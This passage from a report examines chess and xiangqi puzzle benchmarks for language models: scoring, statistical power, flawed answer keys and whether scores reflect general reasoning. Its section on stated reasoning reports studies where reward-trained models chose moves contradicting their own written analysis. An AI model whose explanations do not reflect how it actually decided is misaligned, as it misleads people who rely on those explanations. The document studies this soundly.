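A test that scored only the first move would have given the two best models almost equal scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the reference move in 45.1% of its trials and GPT-5.5 in 42.9%. But Gemini won 22.1% of its trials, and GPT-5.5 won 9.0%.

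Models may also have found many first moves by looking for checks. About 95% of the first moves by these two models gave check, compared with about 11% of legal moves. A random legal move matched the reference 3.3% of the time. If every reference move gives check, picking a check at random would match it roughly 30% of the time. The overall match rate of 26.1% is therefore weak evidence that the models had worked out the mate, although Gemini and GPT-5.5 did better than that rough baseline.

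With three attempts per position, pass@3 is the share of positions a model wins at least once, and pass^3 is the share it wins all three times. Pass@1 is the ordinary win rate. The table gives Sighted results for the five best models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% | 38.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 17.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2% | 13.4% | 0.8% |
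| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

The other seven models won at most 0.8% of their trials. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do.

Gemini won 20 positions once, 19 twice and 7 three times. The same counts can estimate what would happen with only two attempts. For a position with c wins in three trials, the formulas are

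pass@2 = 1 − C(3 − c, 2) / C(3, 2)

pass^2 = C(c, 2) / C(3, 2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. A position won once contributes 2/3 to pass@2, because two of the three possible pairs of trials include the win. It contributes nothing to pass^2. Averaging over all 119 positions gives Gemini 33.1% for pass@2 and 11.2% for pass^2.

If Gemini had the same 22.1% chance of winning from every position, its pass@3 would be 52.7% and its pass^3 would be 1.1%. The actual figures are closer together because its wins are concentrated in certain positions. Even on the 46 positions it won at least once, it won only 57% of its trials.

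Win rates fell quickly as the mates got longer. The third column averages the Sighted results of all 12 models, and the last column gives the chance of winning if each Red move had a 50% chance of being right.

| Plies to mate | Red moves | Win rate | 50% chance per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 4 | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 11 | 6 | 1.8% | 1.6% |

No model had a 50% chance on every move, despite the striking match. Most models had a chance well below 50% on the first move, and the average combines one fairly strong model with several that almost never won. Still, each extra move cut the win rate by roughly a third to a half, so changing the mix of mate lengths will change the scores considerably.

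Models could use a tool to test a line of moves on a copy of the board. In 32.3% of the simulations that the software accepted, the line included an illegal move. When a model tested a legal line and then played the first move of that line, the defender's actual reply differed from the simulated one 49.3% of the time. The tool still seems to have helped. On positions the models had already won at least once, removing both the tool and the board-query commands lowered GPT-5.5's win rate from 39.7% to 25.4% and Gemini's from 48.3% to 33.3%, though Gemini's drop was not statistically significant.

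### What went wrong in XiangqiBench

The average win rate fell from 4.15% in the Sighted condition to 1.82% in the Restricted one. The Restricted prompt described the standard opening position even though the game started from an endgame, so the drop may not be due only to models being unable to see the board. Of the first-turn moves that the software rejected, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening.

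Chai and colleagues then tested the two best models with a corrected prompt. Without board updates or query tools, Gemini won 41.7% of its trials on the selected positions, up from 20.0% on the same positions in the original Restricted condition. GPT-5.5 won 38.1%, up from 9.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the prompt and other feedback, not from hiding the board.

The defender also varied, because Pikafish couldn't load two of the positions and a simpler program played Black in them. The 12 models won 54% of their Sighted trials on those two positions (39 of 72) and 3.3% on the other 117. The two positions accounted for more than a fifth of all Sighted wins, so leaving them out would be fairer.

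A bug also made the software report "no check" after every move, so it labelled checkmates as stalemates. This didn't change the winner, because a player with no legal move loses in Chinese chess. But the bug also disabled the rule against perpetual check during play. The team replayed the games and corrected the results, which turned 20 draws into wins, but they could not undo any moves that the false reports had influenced.

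Invalid or missing commands particularly affected Qwen 3.7 Max, which lost 25.5% of its Sighted trials because of them. It won about 8% of the rest, close to GPT-5.5's 9.0%. The lost trials may have been harder than average, so the two models aren't necessarily that close in chess ability. The published results should show these failures next to the win rate.

### How many items a comparison needs

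A benchmark score is an estimate of how a model would do on all the items the builder could have made in the same way. If a model scores p on N independent items, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

A score of 75% on 100 items has an interval of ± 8.5 points, or 66.5% to 83.5%. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% on *Chess Puzzles* is about ± 9.4 points.

Comparing two models takes more items. Suppose their true success rates are 75% and 80%, and the builder wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. If each model answers a separate sample, the number of items per model is

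N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05²

which is about 1,090. With 100 items per model, the true rates would have to be about 15 points apart, such as 75% and 90%.

The builder can usually do better by giving both models the same items. Items that both solve or both fail then say nothing about which model is better, so only the disagreements add noise. The required number depends on how often exactly one model is right:

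| Share of items where exactly one model is right | Items needed to tell 75% from 80% |
|---|---|
| 35% | about 1,100 |
| 25% | about 780 |
| 15% | about 470 |

The 35% row gives the disagreement rate we'd expect if the two models' successes were unrelated. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the actual rate is usually lower. A builder can estimate it from a pilot test. Even in the most favourable row, the test needs almost five times as many items as *Chess Puzzles* has.

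Repeating the same items reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding new ones. Gemini's 22.1% on XiangqiBench comes from 357 trials on only 119 positions. Accounting for the repeats gives an interval of about ± 5.7 points, compared with about ± 4.3 if the trials were independent. A single trial per position would have given ± 7.5, and even unlimited repeats would leave about ± 4.5, because the choice of positions is itself a source of error.

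Measures such as pass^3 are especially unstable in small tests. When Chai and colleagues drew random sets of 10 positions, Gemini's pass^3 was zero in about half of the sets.

### How wrong keys limit the score

More items don't correct a wrong answer key. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong and a model finds the truly right move with probability a. If its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the keys, its expected score is

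a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em

where m is the chance that a wrong move matches a wrong key. The second term is usually tiny. With three wrong keys in 100 items, a perfect player scores 97%.

Wrong keys matter most when interpreting scores near the top of the scale. If m is zero, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 48.5%, and few of its apparent failures come from wrong keys. A model that is right 97% of the time scores 94.1%, and about half of its apparent failures come from wrong keys. Engine-checked tactical items may have fewer errors than this example assumes, but nobody has measured the rate well.

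Answers missing from the key have a similar effect. If four of 100 items have a second correct move that the key omits, a perfect player who chooses between the two moves at random will score 98% on average.

A model can exceed these limits by making the same mistakes as the answer key. If it runs the engine that produced the key with similar settings, or has trained on the answers, it may score 100% even if three of the key's answers are wrong. When scores pass about 90%, the builder should therefore recheck every item on which several strong models agree on a move that isn't in the key, and a random sample of the items on which they all match the key.

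## Whether the scores measure general reasoning

If the answer keys are correct and there are enough items, a score is a good estimate of how often a model finds the right move in positions of this kind. Readers usually want to draw broader conclusions. The blog post *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* says its author chose chess because it seemed to be the ability that better reasoning would most obviously improve. Epoch AI is more cautious, calling the broader significance of chess low and saying only that its puzzles plausibly measure parts of reasoning such as planning.

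The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The weaker claim is that nobody can answer the questions reliably without working out what happens a few moves later. The stronger claim is that models that score higher on the benchmark also reason better in other tasks, such as planning a software project or checking an argument.

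A test can require calculation without measuring general reasoning. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers requires calculation, but a pocket calculator that does it perfectly can't plan anything. In people, a test that needs no calculation can still predict reasoning. For example, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* notes that people with higher verbal skills also tend to have higher spatial skills.

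The argument that the scores measure general reasoning rests on three features of the items. The rules are fixed, so a model doesn't need facts about the wider world. The positions can be new, so it can't simply recall the answer. And a move is good only if it works against every reply, which seems to require planning against an opponent. Wen and colleagues add that chess has objectively correct answers and a wide range of skill levels.

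None of these features guarantees reasoning. A model still has to know the rules, and Pleiss and colleagues found that models with little or no reasoning often break them on unfamiliar boards. A new position can also contain familiar patterns. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) cite Chase and Simon's classic work on how human experts quickly recognise familiar groups of pieces and so know which moves to analyse. When Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of recent chess studies, they did not accept good moves alone as evidence that a player or program looked ahead.

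### Correlations between benchmarks

If scores on chess items measure general reasoning, models that do well on them should also do well on other tests. Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

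Puzzle tests outside chess show similar agreement. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for one another, and the resulting ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with five established benchmarks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlate closely with scores in mathematics and coding. That result comes from only eight models, and with 20 comparison benchmarks, we'd expect about one correlation to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

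Newer models are better at almost everything, and this shared trend inflates correlations between tests. Suppose two tests measure unrelated abilities, but average scores on both rise by 10 points a year. Among models released in the same year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 8 points and are uncorrelated with scores on the other. If T is the variance caused by release year and U is the variance within a year, the correlation between the tests across all years is T / (T + U).

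| Models in the comparison | T | U | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of releases | 200 | 64 | 0.76 |
| Two consecutive years | 25 | 64 | 0.28 |
| One year | 0 | 64 | 0 |

The first figure is about as high as Epoch AI's median, although the two abilities have nothing in common. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. One of the benchmarks it discusses covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Epoch AI also required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, so individual correlations are imprecise.

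Human ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to the same paper on cognitive-like capabilities. The higher figure for AI models could mean that their abilities are more closely linked than people's, but the example shows that it could also come from comparing several generations of models at once.

One remedy is to control for release date. If two tests correlate at 0.73 with each other and at 0.80 with release date, the correlation that remains is

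(0.73 − 0.80²) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.25

If reasoning improved steadily over the period, controlling for date also removes part of the ability that the tests are supposed to share. The raw correlation probably overstates the evidence for a shared reasoning ability, and the adjusted correlation may understate it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the smallest number of dimensions that can account for benchmark results, and finds that one dimension captures about half the variance. The post offers two explanations that would produce much the same scores. Either a single ability drives performance on everything (a "deep" world), or the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them all (a "contingent" world).

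In the deep world, a higher chess score is good evidence of better general reasoning. In the contingent world, it is good evidence only while developers improve chess and everything else together, and it stops being so when one of them trains heavily on chess.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker dimension, on which several Claude models scored high. These models were good at agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that this pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities.

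Other analyses disagree about how many dimensions benchmark scores have. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, using models released over another wide range of dates, 2019 to 2025. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one earlier study that identified a single general factor with another that identified three. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) predicted missing scores much better with four abilities than with one. Its data also included human results, which fit a single scale badly, and covered only 6% of the possible scores.

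*A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, a blog post, grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models perform on them. All three of its methods placed *Chess Puzzles* with tests of software engineering, command-line work and other economically useful tasks, rather than with competition mathematics. The author guesses that these tests all depend on reasoning through several steps.

The grouping is suggestive but weakly supported, because many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common. The method also compares each model's standing among all the models that took each test. A model that looks average among this year's releases would look excellent among those from 2023, so tests given to the same generation of models will tend to look alike. The author abandoned an earlier method because it grouped benchmarks by release date, and the replacement may not have fully removed the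 problem.

Any comparison of chess scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, should use a version of the index without *Chess Puzzles* or *Mystery Game Puzzles*. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both among the 59 inputs, so part of any correlation with the full index is chess correlating with itself. With so many inputs, the effect is probably small for most models, but it could matter for a model with few other scores.

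A better study would compare models released within a few months of one another. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

### Specialists that can do nothing else

Programs with no general ability can also do well on chess items. Tang trained three versions of KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter language model, only on positions and their best moves. He then tested them on the 600 mate-puzzle positions he had used for Stockfish. The table compares their results with those of Stockfish at its lowest skill level.

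| System | Positions in training | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Stockfish, lowest skill level, depth 20 | Not applicable | 79.3% | 100% |

KinGPT can't hold a conversation or add two numbers, but it did about as well as the weakened engine. Tang removed every puzzle position that also appeared in the test, so its answers weren't memorized from those exact positions. But exact matching doesn't remove near copies, and the 13 million puzzles probably contain many.

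The 2.2% result is harder to interpret because the games-only model had about 244 times fewer positions than the puzzles-only model, as well as a different kind. The result therefore may not mean that training on games doesn't teach a model to solve puzzles. The games-only model also repeated its positions far more often, which encourages memorisation. If a position and its move take up about 70 characters, it went through each position roughly 6,500 times, compared with about 540 for the puzzles-only model. Training a fourth version on 54,681 puzzle positions would help separate the effect of the source from the effect of the amount.

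Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. His results fit that explanation, but accuracy alone can't rule out some calculation inside the network. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* cites Jenner and colleagues, who found evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's neural network. A model may therefore represent future moves even if it writes down no analysis. KinGPT is still strong evidence that a high score doesn't prove general reasoning.

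Full-strength Stockfish certainly calculates, and it found a correct move in all of Tang's test positions, but it can't do anything outside chess. Its score on a benchmark would therefore not measure general reasoning, even if every item required deep calculation.

Queen, the Princeton model, depends on its built-in chess network for puzzles as well as for whole games. Early in training, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake on 73.9% of tactical puzzles. A version without the chess network, which received the same board as text, did so on 9.7%.

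### Does training on chess help with anything else?

If chess and other reasoning tasks draw on the same ability, training on one should improve the other. A chess benchmark's ranking stays informative about general reasoning after models practice chess if the practice improves their other reasoning too, but not if it improves only their chess.

*ChessArena* reports that after chess training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about the same overall on coding, logic and mathematics tests, but improved on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on ZebraLogic. The team attributes the gains mainly to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and gets rewards for good ones. The model's written solutions to logic puzzles also became more systematic and included more checking.

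AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so solving three more adds 10 points. The gains also appeared on only some of the tests, and a few scores will rise by chance when there are several. Still, the changes in how the model worked through puzzles are what we'd expect if it had learned a reusable habit.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gain. The method searches through moves in games, then trains a language model on ranked moves and their consequences. The model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its score on games outside the training set rose from 15% to 39.9%. This is evidence for transfer from game search, though not from chess in particular. The gain also depended on the starting model, because one that already reasoned at length had little room to improve in mathematics.

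Training can also bring out skills a model already had. A model with little practice at writing out its steps might improve in mathematics after reinforcement learning on almost any subject that rewards careful work. To show that the game itself matters, researchers need to train a copy of the same model for equally long on something else, such as formatting tables, and compare the two models.

Other chess studies suggest that specific knowledge matters at least as much as general ability. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three small models on Lichess puzzles. All three levelled off at 25% to 30% accuracy, while players rated around 1800 would be expected to solve about two-thirds of the puzzles. Training the models first on 1,000 written analyses from OpenAI's o3 did not raise this limit.

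The models Hwang and colleagues tested seemed to lack basic chess knowledge. When given a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting board, every untrained model scored 0%. A model that can't keep track of the pieces will fail chess items however well it reasons about other subjects.

Models can exceed this limit. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more puzzles, and began with 10,000 engine-annotated examples, to train two 8-billion-parameter models that found the best move in about 54% of similar puzzle positions. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general reasoning model, on several chess tasks. The smaller model did better because it had much more chess training, so its scores don't show that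 it reasons better in general.

### Strong at mathematics, weaker at simple games

*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the connection from the other direction, by giving simple games to models that are already good at mathematics. Its 412 questions cover four versions of noughts and crosses. One is the ordinary game, and the others use two joined grids, two joined cubes, or squares on a 5×5 board. On average, models scored 41 percentage points lower on these questions than on MATH 500, a set of school-competition problems, and 5 points lower than on the harder AIME 2024.

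The table shows the two best-known models in the test, with percentages of correct answers.

| Test | o3-mini (medium) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 79.6 | 88.9 |
| Two grids | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| Two cubes | 52.2 | 58.9 |
| Squares | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| MATH 500 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that skill in mathematics doesn't ensure success in games that even young children can play. Their results support this, but the models are now several generations old, and a lower average on one test doesn't show whether the models that are best at mathematics are also best at the games. Larger models did better on all the tests, which suggests some agreement, but model size, like release date, can make scores on different tests rise together.

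The answer key adds another problem, because it comes from a short list of rules instead of an exact solver. The program looks for an immediate win, then for a block, then for a fork, which is a move that creates two winning threats at once. It misses wins that take longer. In one sample question about the ordinary game, the cells run from A to I, left to right and top to bottom. White has A and H, Black has B and C, and White is to move:

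| | | |
|---|---|---|
| White | Black | C: Black |
| D | E | F |
| G | H: White | I |

The key accepts G and I, both of which create a fork, but D also wins. D threatens G, so Black has to play there, which threatens E. White blocks at E and now threatens both F and I, and Black can stop only one. The question is where White should play next, not which move wins fastest, so the key marks a correct answer wrong. An exact solver for a nine-cell board would have caught this immediately. Part of the gap between mathematics and games may come from similar errors in the other keys, which no one has checked yet.

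### Whether the stated reasoning supports the move

Some studies look at a model's written analysis to find out how it reached its answer. An example from TTT-Bench shows that a model can choose the right move but reason incorrectly about it. The model correctly chose H, which gave Black two threats at once. In its explanation, however, White blocked one threat and Black played elsewhere, leading to a draw, although Black could have won immediately by carrying out the other threat. The scoring program counted the answer as correct.

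Kim and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch on a larger scale. They first taught two models to compare candidate moves in a fixed format, giving each move an estimated chance of winning. They then trained the models further, rewarding either the right move alone or both the right move and accurate analysis. The last column gives the share of positions in which the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest.

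| Model | Training | Correct move | Move matches analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Examples only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for move and analysis | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for move and analysis | 54.5% | 98.5% |

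Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but left one model contradicting its own analysis nearly 70% of the time. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern outside chess, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. A smaller model's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0%, while the share of its answers that matched its reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

A benchmark that scores only the move would give the last two versions of each model almost the same result, even though someone who planned to rely on their explanations would find the two versions very different.

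Training examples also affect whether a model's reasoning fits its move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a model trained to name the best move immediately, then trained with reinforcement learning, played well but produced reasoning that didn't fit the move it chose. When the model was first trained on lines of four to six plies instead, it reached similar strength and its reasoning stayed consistent with the move.

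In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested whether explanations contain useful information beyond the name of the move. GPT-4.1-mini explained its moves in endgame puzzles, and two other models then tried to identify the chosen move. In a 50-puzzle comparison, they succeeded 68% and 74% of the time with the full explanation. When the explanation's moves were hidden, their success rates fell to 7% and 2%, hardly better than the 5% and 1% from the board alone.

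These low figures may partly reflect the two readers, which were weak at chess and often failed to give a usable move. An explanation with every move removed is also hard for a person to follow. More worryingly, Parfenova also found that adding an explanation from a different puzzle made a model less likely to rank the correct move among its top three, by 16 to 18 percentage points for two of the three styles of explanation. Plausible but irrelevant chess commentary can therefore change which moves a model prefers.

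Consistency between a model's written analysis and its move doesn't prove that the analysis produced the move, because the model might choose first and then write an analysis to fit. Tang cites an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models did as well or better after training on reasoning steps that were wrong or incoherent. A model that explains its move poorly may also have calculated well without writing the calculation down. The same caution applies to TsuGO's search-efficiency score, which relies on what models write.

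Benchmark builders can get more direct evidence by asking the model for the reply that refutes a tempting move, or by having it play the position out. In XiangqiBench, models that found the preferred first move usually failed to win.

### Chess and ability in people

Research on people offers limited support for the stronger claim. Chess skill correlates only modestly with cognitive ability. A meta-analysis cited in *LLM CHESS* found that chess players outperform non-players on cognitive tests related to intelligence. But people who do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing, so the finding doesn't show that chess caused the difference.

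Researchers still dispute whether chess lessons improve mathematics. Children in a chess programme also get a new activity and extra attention, and studies try to separate the effects of these from the effect of chess itself. A fair comparison therefore needs another group that learns something equally new, such as a different board game.

Even if puzzle scores correlated strongly with general reasoning in people, the correlation would not necessarily hold for AI models. No person can study 13 million puzzles, so people's scores can reflect how quickly they learn from limited practice. A developer, however, can keep training a model on more puzzles until its score rises.

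### When the test could still be valid

Chess items can still be informative about general-purpose models even though specialists such as KinGPT and Stockfish solve them, as long as the general-purpose models use abilities that they also use elsewhere. Similarly, an arithmetic test meant for schoolchildren can measure what they have learned even though a pocket calculator gets full marks on it.

This reply depends on the models having had roughly similar amounts of chess practice, or at least too little to account for the differences in their scores, and builders have to check that. Unequal practice is a serious concern because KinGPT shows how cheaply a developer could raise a chess score using free data. Builders can look for it by comparing results on the public generator with results on a private one or an unfamiliar game.

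The models must also take the test without an engine or an attached chess network. The scores must predict performance on unrelated tasks among models of the same generation, because most correlations published so far mix old and new models.

Even then, a chess score may add little to the results of other benchmarks. If mathematics and coding results predict a model's performance on a new task just as well without the chess score, the chess test can still be useful as a cheaper or less contaminated way to measure the same thing, but it isn't a distinct measure of reasoning.

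A builder can test the stronger claim, that chess scores measure general reasoning, on future model releases. Before the results of a named test that involves no games are known, the builder picks 20 pairs of models and predicts that the better chess model in each pair will also do better on that test. The models in each pair should have clearly different chess scores and release dates within three months of each other, and no model should appear in more than one pair. Guessing would get 15 or more of the 20 predictions right only about 2% of the time. If the predictions do no better than guessing, the builder should describe the benchmark as a test of chess.
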